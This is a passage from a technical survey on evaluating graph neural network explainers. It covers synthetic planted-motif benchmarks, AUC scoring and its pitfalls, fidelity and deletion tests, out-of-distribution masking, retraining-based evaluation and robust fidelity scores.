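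*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) further supports the negative result, for explanations that describe the answer as constant within a region. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines what a recipient can learn about a model from an explanation. Gradient explanations are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point does not constrain the function elsewhere. They become informative if the recipient knows that the model's gradients and curvature are low. The ceilings of Agarwal and colleagues are likewise useful only for models whose output changes little when their input changes slightly.

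It is unclear how much of this applies to GNNs. Most GNN explainers return a set of edges, without a region or rule that an auditor could compare with other cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge that their framework does not cover the Shapley methods they discuss, and it does not cover GNN explainers based on Shapley values, such as SubgraphX, either. Their lower bound also requires some features that vary continuously, and Cora's word lists have none. Still, the difficulty is unlikely to disappear on graphs, because an edge mask without a region gives an outsider even less to check.

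Passing such an audit would not show that a provider can be trusted, because its explanations can match the classifier locally and still mislead in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a third party needs access to the model itself. Researchers who test explainers on models they trained have this access, so the result is less of an obstacle for them than for a bank's customers.

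## Synthetic graphs with a planted answer

Researchers can create synthetic graphs by inserting a pattern that determines the labels. They can then compare an explanation with the pattern, which serves as the ground truth. Tortorella (2025) describes the usual evaluation as starting with a dataset annotated in this way.

### The standard datasets

Most of these datasets go back to Ying and colleagues, who built four of them to test GNNExplainer. For BA-Shapes, they started from a 300-node random graph grown by the Barabási–Albert (BA) procedure, which adds one node at a time and tends to link it to nodes that already have many neighbours. They attached 80 "houses" to random nodes of this graph and added some random edges as noise. Each house has five nodes and six edges, which form a square with a triangle on top. The model has to classify each of the 700 nodes as the top, middle or bottom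 of a house, or as outside any house.

BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and adds node features that differ between them, which gives eight classes. Tree-Cycles attaches six-node cycles to a balanced binary tree, and the model has to tell cycle nodes from tree nodes. Tree-Grid replaces the cycles with 3-by-3 grids.

Luo and colleagues added the BA-2Motifs dataset when they introduced PGExplainer. Its task is to classify whole 25-node graphs. Half contain a house motif and the other half contain a five-node cycle, and the motif determines the label.

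Published descriptions of these datasets are sometimes inconsistent. Luo and colleagues give BA-2Motifs 800 graphs in their text and 1,000 in their table. They also describe Tree-Cycles as having 80 cycles but count 871 nodes, which fits a tree of 511 nodes with 60 cycles. Such small differences can affect comparisons between papers, because researchers have reused the datasets for years. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) still tested its method, *GFlowExplainer*, on all five datasets, plus one set of molecules.

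### Scoring an explanation against the motif

Ying and colleagues treat the comparison as edge classification, where edges inside the motif should get high importance scores and all other edges low ones. Luo and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores average 0.5.

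Ying and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer beat gradients and attention weights by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid. Luo and colleagues reported gains for PGExplainer of up to 13.0% in node classification and 24.7% in graph classification. These are relative gains. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the best rival's AUC was at most 0.80 where PGExplainer gained 24.7%.

Other evaluations did not fully reproduce PGExplainer's lead. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) ran several methods on BA-Shapes and BA-Community. GNN-LRP, which assigns scores to routes through the network, did best on BA-Shapes, and GNNExplainer did best on BA-Community. PGExplainer fell short of its original results both in the survey and in a separate reproduction that the survey cites. The AUC also restricts which methods can be compared. The survey left out SubgraphX because it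 returns a subgraph rather than a score for each edge.

A useless explanation can still have a high AUC when the motif is a small part of the graph. Suppose a node's computation graph contains the six edges of a house and 600 others, and an explainer ranks 30 of the others above the whole house. The AUC is 0.95, but none of the top 30 edges belong to the house. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) contrasts the AUC with the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how many of the top-ranked edges are correct. That area is about 0.10 in this example.

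Researchers also use the planted answer to choose the size of the explanation. Ying and colleagues set the maximum size for the synthetic datasets to the size of the planted motif, and Luo and colleagues show as many edges in their illustrations as the motif contains. A user with a real graph doesn't know this number. Using it does not affect an AUC computed from a fixed set of scores, but it makes the pictures in these papers look better than those a user would get.

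### Five objections

All these scores assume that the trained model uses the planted motif. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) raised five objections to this assumption, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises them.

A model that has to separate two motifs needs to recognise only one, because it can use a bias term, a constant added regardless of the input, to predict the other class by default. *DT+GNN* (2022) introduces a GNN built from decision trees, so a reader can follow its rules and see this happen. On a dataset of houses and cycles, the model learned to recognise houses and treated cycles as "not houses". Its explanations for houses were correct, but those for cycles did not match the planted cycles. The model did not use the cycles, so no explainer could have found them in its reasoning.

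Redundant evidence causes a different problem. If a graph contains two houses and one is enough for the prediction, as one flagged neighbour was in the flag model, the model may ignore the second or gain nothing from it. An explainer that returns one house has found a sufficient explanation, but it is scored as missing half the answer if the planted answer includes both.

A trivial method may also find the planted answer without examining the model. Faber and colleagues mention picking the nearest neighbours or using personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walk from the target node visits each other node. In Tree-Cycles, with three rounds of message passing and no random edges nearby, the cycle node opposite the point of attachment receives messages only over the cycle's six edges, so any six-edge explanation is perfect. For the two cycle nodes next to it, the computation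 graph has seven edges, so even a random choice of six includes at least five from the cycle. Only a comparison with a baseline explanation of the same size would reveal how easy these cases are.

The model may also be too weak to have learned the motif. In BA-Shapes, a model that puts every node in the "outside any house" class is right for 300 of 700 nodes, or 43%, without using the houses at all. If an explainer doesn't highlight houses when applied to such a model, the training is at fault. Reporting the model's accuracy and explaining only correct predictions both help, although a weak model can still be right by defaulting to one class.

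The last objection is that an architecture may force the model to use edges outside the motif. If a house node is attached to a base node with 50 neighbours, a GCN's normalisation makes the weight of the base node's message depend on all 50 edges. An explainer that gives these edges some importance is describing the GCN correctly, but its score drops for each one it ranks above a house edge.

Four of the five objections are mainly reasons why a good explainer can score badly. The other, trivial explanations, lets a bad explainer score well. These two kinds of error do not cancel out, because they depend on the dataset and the model in different ways.

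### Benchmarks with a harder answer

Faber and colleagues proposed three replacements: an infection task, a community task and a task with negative evidence. Their published code uses four layers by default, but only one for negative evidence. As Longa and colleagues describe it, the infection task uses a random directed graph of 1,000 nodes. Each possible edge exists with probability 0.004, so a node has about four incoming edges on average. Fifty nodes are infected, and each node's features show whether it is infected. The model has to predict the length of the shortest path from an infected node, with one class each for lengths 0 to 3 and another for anything longer.

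For a node three steps from the nearest infected one, a path of three edges is a correct explanation. About 84 edges (4 + 16 + 64) lead towards the node within three steps, so a random choice of three is unlikely to be right. Choosing the nearest edges doesn't work either, because usually only one of the node's four incoming edges is on the path. The objection about trivial explanations therefore applies much less to this task than to Tree-Cycles.

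It does not fully answer the objection about bias terms. In Longa and colleagues' simplified version, nodes at least three steps from any infected node form a single class. The expected explanation for this class is every path of up to two steps that leads to the node, since ruling out a nearby infection requires checking all of them. But a model can add up signals from infected nodes and predict "far away" whenever the total is zero. No edge then supports the prediction, and deleting any of them leaves it unchanged. Whether all the edges or none of them explain the prediction depends on what one wants an explanation to do when a prediction is based on the absence of infected nodes nearby.

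The task with negative evidence tests whether an explainer can separate edges that oppose a prediction from edges that have no effect. It is the red-and-blue task from the previous section, on which He, Mishne and colleagues found that GNNExplainer cannot make this distinction. The earlier datasets could not reveal this weakness because their scoring only separates edges inside the motif from edges outside it.

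### When part of the house is enough

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* compared how well the planted house and smaller structures inside it predict the label, using entropy, the measure of uncertainty in GNNExplainer's objective. A square or a triangle often predicted the label as well as the whole house did.

How well a triangle substitutes for a house depends on the base graph, which dataset designers usually treat as background. In a simplified case, suppose half of a set of graphs contain a house, which includes a triangle. Before looking at a graph, one has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is in that half, and seeing the house removes all of it. Seeing a triangle also removes all of it if no other graph contains one. If one in ten of the other graphs contains a triangle by chance, a graph with a triangle has a house with probability 0.91, and 0.44 bits of uncertainty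 remain.

An explainer that minimises the size of its explanation should return the triangle whenever the triangle alone is enough for the model's prediction. GNNExplainer's size penalty is lower for three edges than for six. It may therefore return less of the planted answer as it optimises its objective better, and an evaluator who expects the house will count the missing edges as mistakes.

BA-2Motifs is even more awkward because the house in one class differs from the five-node cycle in the other by a single edge, the crossbeam between the house's two middle nodes. That edge alone could reasonably explain why a model chose "house" over "cycle". The table gives the AUC of several explanations when the explainer scores the marked edges 1 and all others 0.

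| Marked edges | Number of house edges | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole house | 6 | 1.00 |
| Square | 4 | 0.83 |
| Triangle | 3 | 0.75 |
| Crossbeam | 1 | 0.58 |
| All edges of the graph | 6 | 0.50 |

Even the last row could be a faithful explanation of a successful model. The BA procedure adds a fixed number of edges for each new node, so base graphs of equal size have the same number of edges. If the dataset is built just as Luo and colleagues describe, a graph with a house has exactly one more edge than a graph with a cycle. A model can then classify every graph by counting edges, and every edge contributes equally to the count. An explainer that correctly gives every edge the same importance has an AUC of 0.50, the same as random guessing.

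Tree-Cycles also permits a shortcut, because most nodes on a cycle have two neighbours, while most nodes inside the tree have one or three. On this dataset, the decision-tree model in *DT+GNN* first identified nodes with two neighbours and then used their positions to classify the nodes next to them. For a node far from the point where the cycle attaches to the tree, this rule uses only the four nearest edges of the cycle and does not depend on whether the cycle closes. The planted answer includes all six edges.

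### When a high score is wrong

The problem so far has mainly been that a faithful explainer can get a low score. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao et al., 2023) tests the opposite case. In its MixMotif dataset, each graph has a base and a motif, and a parameter $\gamma$ controls how strongly the base type is associated with the motif type. At $\gamma=0$ there is no association, so the base does not help predict the label. At higher values the model can learn to use the base, and a good explanation should then reveal this bias.

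PGExplainer gave similar explanations for the clean model and the biased one, and both closely matched the planted motifs. This is a success by the usual scoring, but a developer looking for the bias would have missed it, even though explainers are supposed to help in that situation.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the right explanation for the biased model. The model might use the motif for some graphs and the base for others, so some explanations that match the motif could be correct. They also ran the comparison in a paper that proposes a competing method. Still, if the model did change what it relied on, an explanation that stayed the same cannot have been faithful in both cases.

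PGExplainer may be especially prone to this error because its shared network scores edges from the GNN's final node embeddings. Those embeddings can encode whether an edge belongs to a house even if the model's output hardly depends on the house. Luo and colleagues regard the shared network as an advantage because it gives a global view of the model, but it can also let the explainer find the motif regardless of why the model made a particular prediction.

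### A generator with adjustable answers

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) responded to these problems with GraphXAI, a software library for testing explainers, and ShapeGGen, a generator of synthetic graphs. Researchers can vary the size of a graph, how many neighbours its nodes have, and whether linked nodes tend to be alike. ShapeGGen supplies each graph with a planted explanation designed to avoid the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified.

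Varying one property at a time is an improvement on BA-Shapes, where a poor score could come from the motif, the base graph or the noise. GraphXAI can also store several correct explanations for one prediction and compare the explainer's output with the closest one. If a node has two house motifs nearby and either is enough to justify the prediction, an explainer no longer loses points for choosing only one.

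In the experiments, current explainers failed when the planted explanation was large, and their explanations often did not preserve the model's fairness properties. The failure on large explanations matters because the classic motifs have only five to nine nodes, and there is no reason to expect the evidence in a financial network to be that small. The explainers may be unable to recover large patterns, or the trained models may use only part of them. Partial use becomes more likely as the pattern grows, because a larger pattern has more parts that a model could do without.

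ShapeGGen controls how the labels are generated, but not which patterns a model learns to use to predict them. If two patterns occur together in the data, a model can use either, and even a carefully designed dataset may contain an association its designers did not notice. In BA-2Motifs, for example, it is easy to overlook that the edge count is associated with the label. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, also warns that it is not always clear whether a model used the ground truth in its decision.

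### Eight architectures on the same tasks

A model's architecture partly determines which rule it learns, yet most early comparisons used only one architecture. The 2020 survey, for example, tested only a GCN. Longa and colleagues compared twelve explainers on six datasets and eight architectures. The architectures were GCN, GAT, GIN, GraphSAGE, GraphConv, a network based on Chebyshev polynomials, and two models that combine nodes in more elaborate ways, MinCutPool and Set2Set.

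Two of their datasets were BA-Shapes and the infection task. They designed the other four for graph classification:

- **Grid** asks whether a graph contains a 3-by-3 grid. The base graphs in the positive class are nine nodes smaller, so the total number of nodes does not give the answer away.
- **Grid-House** has a grid and a house in every positive graph, and only one of the two in every negative graph. Finding a single motif is therefore not enough.
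- **Stars** asks how many star-shaped structures a graph contains, with three and four stars in the same class.
- **House-Color** has one to three houses per graph, one of them in a single colour. The label depends on whether that house is blue or green.

Grid removes one shortcut, but its negative class has no motif, so a model can still predict that class by default. Grid-House is more demanding because both classes contain motifs. A model that detects only houses will misclassify every negative graph that has a house and no grid.

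An architecture can make some of these rules impossible to learn. BA-Shapes has no node features, so researchers have to supply them, and they often give every node the same constant. A GAT takes a weighted average of the neighbours' values, so nodes that start out identical remain identical after any number of layers, and the model cannot tell a house from the base graph. The version of GraphSAGE that Longa and colleagues used also averages over the neighbours and has the same problem. A GIN adds the values up, so it can count neighbours from the first layer.

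Architectures also differ in how far across the graph they collect information. In the infection task, Longa and colleagues used two layers, which lets a GCN collect information from two steps away, while a single layer of the Chebyshev network covers several steps. Two models with the same accuracy may therefore use different parts of the graph, and their explanations need not match.

The scoring procedure can also exclude faithful explanations. Longa and colleagues measured plausibility separately from fidelity, which deletion tests measure. They scored only correct predictions and discarded any explanation whose highest and lowest scores differed by less than 0.001. This second filter removes explanations that give everything nearly the same score, but such a flat explanation may be the right one for a prediction made by default. For example, if a GAT with constant features classifies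 every node in BA-Shapes as "outside any house", it is correct for the 300 base nodes. A faithful explainer gives flat scores for all of them, so the filter discards its explanations but keeps those of an explainer that returns noise.

### Showing that a model needs the pattern

A high score is evidence of faithfulness only if the model provably needs the planted pattern. For a house with six edges, a researcher can test this directly by running the model on all 64 combinations of kept and deleted edges. Doing this for 500 graphs takes 32,000 predictions, which a small GNN can make quickly. If the model still predicts "house" when only the triangle is left, the correct explanation should include the triangle but not the other three edges.

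A graph with half a house may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's answer may reflect how unusual the graph is. The researcher can reduce this problem by including such fragments in the training data, labelled as "no house". The model then has to distinguish the whole house from a triangle, a square and a five-node cycle. Adding extra edges to some of the base graphs would stop it from using the edge count. The test with deleted edges is still necessary, because a model can succeed on the training data without applying the intended rule to every graph.

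For simple models, the correct explanation can be derived from the model itself rather than from the rule that produced the labels. In the one-layer linear version of the red-and-blue task, each neighbour's contribution can be calculated from the weights. An explanation that contradicts this calculation is wrong, so GNNExplainer's failure to separate opposing edges from irrelevant ones is stronger evidence against it than a low score on BA-Shapes. Success on such a model is less conclusive, because a method can be exact for a linear model and still go wrong in a deep network.

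## Deletion tests and the problem of unfamiliar graphs

Deletion tests do not need a planted answer, which most real graphs lack. The evaluator removes part of the graph, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes.

### The two fidelity scores

Suppose a model gives a molecule a probability of 0.90 of being mutagenic. Without the explanation subgraph the probability falls to 0.30, and with the explanation subgraph alone it is 0.85. Fid+ is the first drop, 0.60, and Fid- is the second, 0.05. Over $N$ graphs the scores are averages:

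$$\mathrm{Fid}_+=\frac1N\sum_{i}\big[p(G_i)-p(G_i\setminus S_i)\big],\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_-=\frac1N\sum_{i}\big[p(G_i)-p(S_i)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class, $S_i$ is the explanation subgraph, and $G_i\setminus S_i$ is the graph without it. A high Fid+ indicates that the subgraph is necessary, and a low Fid- indicates that it is sufficient. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) also examines the difference between the two scores, which is 0.55 in this example.

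Researchers compute these scores in different ways. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) uses the absolute value of each drop. If the explanation alone lowers the probability by 0.2 for one graph and raises it by 0.2 for another, Fid- averages 0 with signed differences and 0.2 with absolute ones. Another version compares predicted classes instead of probabilities. With two classes, a fall in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 then counts as a complete change, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as no change.

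Both scores also favour large explanations, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their improved scores have the same limitation.

### Graphs unlike the training data

Training fits a model only to graphs like those in the training data. MUTAG is a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations. Its molecules have about 30 atoms on average, while the nitro group that should explain a mutagenic prediction has only three, one nitrogen and two oxygens joined by two edges. No molecule in the dataset consists of a nitro group alone, so that graph is out-of-distribution, and the model was never trained on what to output for it.

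An invented model shows how this distorts a score. The model adds 5 for each nitro group and 0.1 for each atom, subtracts 5, and turns the total into a probability. All its training molecules have 30 atoms, so a molecule with one nitro group scores 3, a probability of 0.95, and a molecule without one scores −2, a probability of 0.12. The nitro group alone has three atoms and scores 0.3. The probability falls to 0.57, so Fid- is 0.38. An evaluator would conclude that the explanation misses much of the evidence, although the other atoms never helped the model distinguish between training molecules.

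Amara and colleagues looked for this effect in a GIN trained on MUTAG. They took the model's graph embeddings just after the readout and projected them onto a plane with t-SNE and UMAP. In both projections, the explanation subgraphs of toxic molecules lay closer to the non-toxic molecules than to the toxic ones. The model classified these subgraphs as non-toxic, even though chemists regard them as toxic. Such projections can distort distances, but the changed predictions do not depend on them.

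They also deleted edges in the worst possible order, starting with those outside the ground truth. On BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset they built, each graph contains either houses or grids, and their GIN classified every test graph correctly. The motifs make up 6.5% of the edges, so deleting 90% of the edges in this order leaves every house and grid intact, but the accuracy still fell. When they retrained the model on the reduced graphs, the accuracy stayed constant, so the information needed for the task was still there. The original model either relied on the base graph in some way or gave unreliable answers on such sparse graphs.

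Another of their results is weaker evidence than it looks. On BA-2Motifs, random edge scores received the best sufficiency score, and on a dataset of handwritten digits the inverse of the ground truth did. But they scored these baselines with full masks and cut every explainer down to its top 10 edges, so the baselines kept far more of the graph. That is an advantage whether or not the reduced graphs are unfamiliar.

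Better explanations would not remove the problem, according to Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*. They masked molecules using the ground-truth explanation and still found that the model's internal numbers shifted away from those for the intact graph. They attribute this to the masks, which multiply messages by a number between 0 and 1 and so make them smaller. If $\eta_e$ is edge $e$'s share of the total squared length of all messages in a layer and $\rho_e$ is its mask weight, their theorem limits what remains:

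$$\frac{\text{message scale with mask}}{\text{message scale without mask}}\ \le\ 1-\sum_e(1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

An edge with a 20% share and a mask weight of 0.5 lowers the scale by at least 15%. This figure is exact for the first layer. In later layers, the masked graph can have larger messages than the original. For example, a node that receives 3 and −2 passes on 1, but it passes on 3 if the mask removes the −2. In the reported measurements, though, masking did shrink the messages, and the difference between masked and unmasked messages grew with depth.

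### Noise in place of deletion

An evaluator can avoid shrinking the graph by replacing the unselected part with random values. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *Zorro*, do this with node features and leave all edges in place. Their score, RDT-Fidelity, takes its name from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress a signal and still reconstruct it. The evaluator fixes the selected features of the selected nodes, fills every other entry with a value drawn at random from the same feature elsewhere in the dataset, and runs the model. RDT-Fidelity is the share of such runs in which the predicted class stays the same:

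$$\mathcal F(S)=\mathbb E_{Z}\big[\mathbb 1\{\Phi(X)=\Phi(X\odot M_S+Z\odot(1-M_S))\}\big]$$

$\Phi$ is the model's predicted class, $X$ holds the features, $M_S$ is 1 for the selected entries and 0 elsewhere, and $Z$ is the noise. The score measures sufficiency against many backgrounds instead of one. Zorro, the explainer introduced in the same paper, adds nodes and features one at a time until the score passes a threshold.

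They compared methods on 300 nodes from each of three citation networks, with 100 noise samples per score. The table gives their results for a GCN on Cora. The middle column shows how often the prediction stayed the same when they set everything unselected to zero.

| Explanation | Rest set to zero | Rest filled with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Gradient | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PGExplainer | 0.51 | 0.50 |
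| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Zorro, threshold 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer appear equally good when features are replaced with zeros, but replacing them with noise reveals a difference. The gradient explanations do no better than an empty explanation. On PubMed, another of the networks, setting every feature to zero left a GIN's prediction unchanged for half of the nodes, so it is essential to include an empty explanation as a baseline.

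Zorro's lead in RDT-Fidelity is weak evidence that its explanations are better, since it searches for explanations that score high on that measure. Its explanations were small, however, with roughly 15 features and five nodes. Funke and colleagues measure size by the entropy of the mask. GNNExplainer's feature masks on Cora had an entropy of 7.27, the maximum for the dataset's 1,433 word features (ln 1,433), so GNNExplainer gave all the words nearly equal weight.

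The noise also creates unfamiliar inputs. Drawing each word separately produces papers with word combinations that nobody would write, and on a molecule the same procedure could replace a carbon atom that has four bonds with a hydrogen atom. The score also fails when a model relies only on structure. If every node in BA-Shapes has the same constant feature, random draws never change the input, so even the empty explanation scores 1. In the flag model from the first section, where half the flags are 1, the empty explanation scores 0.75 because at least one of two random flags is 1 three times out of four.

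Luo, Yin and colleagues' explainer applies noise to the messages instead. It mixes each message with a random vector of the same length, so that the message's expected squared length does not change. This removes the shrinkage, but a message with the right length can still be unlike any the model has processed. For instance, messages that come directly from a ReLU have no negative entries, while about half the entries of a random vector are negative.

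### Retraining on the reduced graphs

Retraining tackles unfamiliarity by teaching the model about the reduced graphs. Researchers first used this approach for image models, and Funke and colleagues believe they were the first to apply it to GNN explainers. The GInX-Eval procedure has four steps:

1. Run an explainer on every graph and rank the edges by importance.
2. Delete the top 10% of them from all training and test graphs.
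3. Fine-tune the trained model on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs, and repeat the procedure for 20%, 30% and so on.

The GInX score is one minus the accuracy, so a high score means that the deleted edges carried information the model could not replace. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to early drops in accuracy. A 30-point drop in the first step adds 0.30 to EdgeRank, while the same drop between 80% and 90% deletion adds 0.06.

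On BA-HouseGrid, the procedure distinguished three reference rankings of the edges. Accuracy fell sharply at 10% deletion when the ground-truth edges were deleted first, fell only after 20% when edges were deleted at random, and did not fall when the ground-truth edges were deleted last. When the model was not retrained, accuracy fell for all three orders.

Amara and colleagues then tested a dozen explainers on six datasets for graph classification. They report that random deletion removed more informative edges than Grad-CAM (a gradient method from image recognition), Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer, while GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did about as well as the ground truth. With the usual sufficiency score, they found the opposite order, and gradient methods and occlusion ranked above GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer.

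An explainer's failure to beat random deletion is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because on every dataset with a known ground truth except Benzene, random deletion hurt the model about as much as deleting the ground truth. This is partly because the comparison deletes more edges than the ground truth contains in all five of the datasets where it is known. In MUTAG, for example, the ground truth covers 3.9% of the edges but the comparison deletes 10%, so more than half of the edges deleted under the ground-truth ranking are arbitrary.

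Retraining also lets the model learn to predict the label from the deletion itself. Suppose an explainer correctly selects the nitrogen–oxygen bonds in every mutagenic molecule. Deleting them leaves a nitrogen atom with no oxygen attached, which the fine-tuned model can learn to recognise. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the correct explanation gets a poor score.

Setting edge weights to zero instead of removing the edges makes this leak worse. The GIN that Amara and colleagues used adds the edge weight to the message, so an edge with weight zero still passes on the neighbour's values. When they removed 90% of MUTAG's edges, starting with the ground-truth edges, the retrained model lost 18% or 28% of its accuracy (the paper gives both figures). When they set the weights to zero instead, it lost 10%.

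Training time is moderate for small datasets. With ten deletion levels and five repetitions, the reported times come to about 20 minutes per explainer for a GIN on BA-2Motifs and four hours for a GAT on the digits. Amara and colleagues recommend the procedure for checking other scores and ground truths, but not for routine use.

### Whether retraining tests the original model

The main objection to retraining is that it measures what information the data contain, whereas an explanation should show what the original model used. Suppose that every mutagenic molecule in a dataset has both a nitro group and a bromine atom, that no other molecule has either, and that the original model relies only on the nitro group. An explainer that returns only the nitro group is correct, but after that group is deleted, the retrained model can use the bromine instead and keep its accuracy, so the explanation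 is scored as worthless. An explainer that returns both gets the highest score, although removing the bromine would not have changed any of the original model's predictions.

Real data often contain this kind of redundancy. On MUTAG, accuracy was still 85% after half the edges were deleted at random, compared with 91% on the full graphs. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated edges can hide a loss until all of them are removed. Starting from the trained weights does not prevent the model from switching, because fine-tuning runs for up to 200 passes over the data, as long as the original training.

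Zheng and colleagues make the same distinction formally. A task is explainable if a small subgraph contains nearly all the information about the true label $Y$, and a classifier is explainable if a small subgraph contains nearly all the information about its own output $\hat Y$. A model that always gives the same output is explainable in the second sense on any task, even an impossible one. They prove that the two notions come together for accurate classifiers. If an explanation leaves at most $\zeta$ bits of information about the output unexplained, and the classifier has an error rate of $\epsilon$, then with two classes the same explanation leaves at most

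$$\zeta+h(\epsilon),\qquad h(\epsilon)=-\epsilon\log_2\epsilon-(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits about the true label. At MUTAG's error rate of 9%, $h$ is about 0.45 bits, which is a loose limit when the label itself has at most 1 bit.

The theorem does not answer the objection. It implies that a good explanation of an accurate model also explains the task, but an explanation of the task need not explain the model. The bromine atom, for example, explains the task, yet the model ignores it. The theorem also requires that whenever one graph contains the explanation of another, both have the same explanation. Zheng and colleagues list BA-2Motifs among the datasets that satisfy this condition, but every house contains a five-node cycle, and houses and cycles have different labels and planted explanations.

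The objection therefore holds wherever the data are redundant. Retraining can show that a dataset's supposed answer carries information about the label, which helps in judging the benchmarks of the previous section, but it can't show which of two equally informative patterns a model used. Zheng and colleagues add that an evaluator often cannot retrain the model being explained.

### Deleting a few edges at random

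Their own remedy makes the deletions smaller and leaves the model unchanged. For the necessity score, the evaluator deletes each edge of the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$. For the sufficiency score, the evaluator keeps the whole explanation and keeps each other edge with probability $\alpha_2$. Averaging over repeated samples gives the robust versions of Fid+ and Fid-. The ordinary scores are the special case $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$. The experiments used 50 samples each, with $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=0.9$, so the model only processed graphs close to the original.

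To check the scores, Zheng and colleagues damaged ground-truth explanations by known amounts. They deleted between 0% and 90% of the correct edges, added between 0% and 90% of the other edges, and compared each score with the edit distance from the ground truth. The table shows the rank correlations, averaged over the amounts added. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fid+ and +1 for Fid−.

| Model | Dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid- | Robust Fid- |
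|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN | BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN | BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN | MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

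The ordinary scores are close to useless in several rows, while the robust ones are nearly perfect in seven of eight. For the GIN on Tree-Grid, every version of the score ranks the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this GIN generalises poorly. If it never learned to use the grids, edit distance is the wrong standard and the fidelity scores may be correct. Likewise, the successes are evidence for the robust scores only if those models did use the motifs.

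The supporting theory assumes that a model's chance of giving the best possible answer falls steadily as a graph differs from familiar ones by more edges. The assumed chance is therefore the same for two graphs that each lack one bond, even if one has lost a hydrogen and the other has a broken ring.

Small deletions can also miss redundant evidence. In the flag model, the prediction changes only when edges A–B and A–C are both removed, and the ordinary Fid+ for the pair is 1. With $\alpha_1=0.1$, both edges are removed in only 1% of samples, so the robust Fid+ is 0.01. If 50 samples are drawn, there is a 61% chance that none of them removes both edges, and the pair then gets the same score as an irrelevant edge.

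The size of the explanation also affects the score. Suppose the loss of any edge in a motif lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30. A six-edge house loses at least one edge in 47% of samples and has a robust Fid+ of 0.28. A two-edge nitro group loses at least one in 19% of samples and has a robust Fid+ of 0.11, although the model depends on it just as much. The scores can rank explanations of equal size for one model, but their absolute values mean little.

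### Fine-tuning on random masks and reweighting

Another repair is to fine-tune on masks that do not come from the explainer. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) describes the usual form: researchers train a separate evaluator on graphs with randomly chosen edges removed and query it instead of the original model. Because the deletions are random, they carry no information about the label, and one evaluator works for every explainer. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning to make masked inputs familiar to the model. In its experiments on several kinds of data, it assessed explanations better than earlier scores did, and under certain conditions its results also reflected the size of the true explanation.

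Random masks train a model to handle random deletions, but explanations are not random subgraphs. If a graph has 60 edges, six of which form a house, and each edge is kept with probability 0.1, the chance that exactly the house remains is about one in 300 million. The evaluator's training data will therefore not have included isolated houses. *RAW-Explainer* raises a similar concern about knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. Explanations there usually concentrate around the entities being queried, while uniform deletion spreads over the whole graph. The evaluator is also still a different model from the one being explained. The objection to retraining is weaker here because the masks do not specifically remove what the original model used, but nothing guarantees that the evaluator follows the same rule.

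OAR (out-of-distribution-resistant adversarial robustness) keeps the original model and changes how much each altered graph counts. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) describes its three steps. OAR starts by holding the explanation fixed and considering the smallest change to the rest of the graph that would alter the prediction. If the explanation contains what matters, this change should have to be large. Finding it exactly is hard, so OAR generates random changes instead, then weights the results so that graphs resembling the original data count for more.

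Suppose a model gives the original class a probability of 0.8 on an altered graph that looks like a normal molecule and 0.2 on one that does not. The plain average is 0.5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.74, which is closer to how the model behaves on real molecules. The weighted score depends on the method used to measure resemblance to normal molecules. If nearly all the altered graphs look strange, the score depends mostly on the few that look normal. Random changes can also miss the particular change that would flip the prediction, so a high score does not establish robustness against an adversary. OAR never removes the explanation, so it tests only sufficiency.

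### Scoring explanations by generalisation

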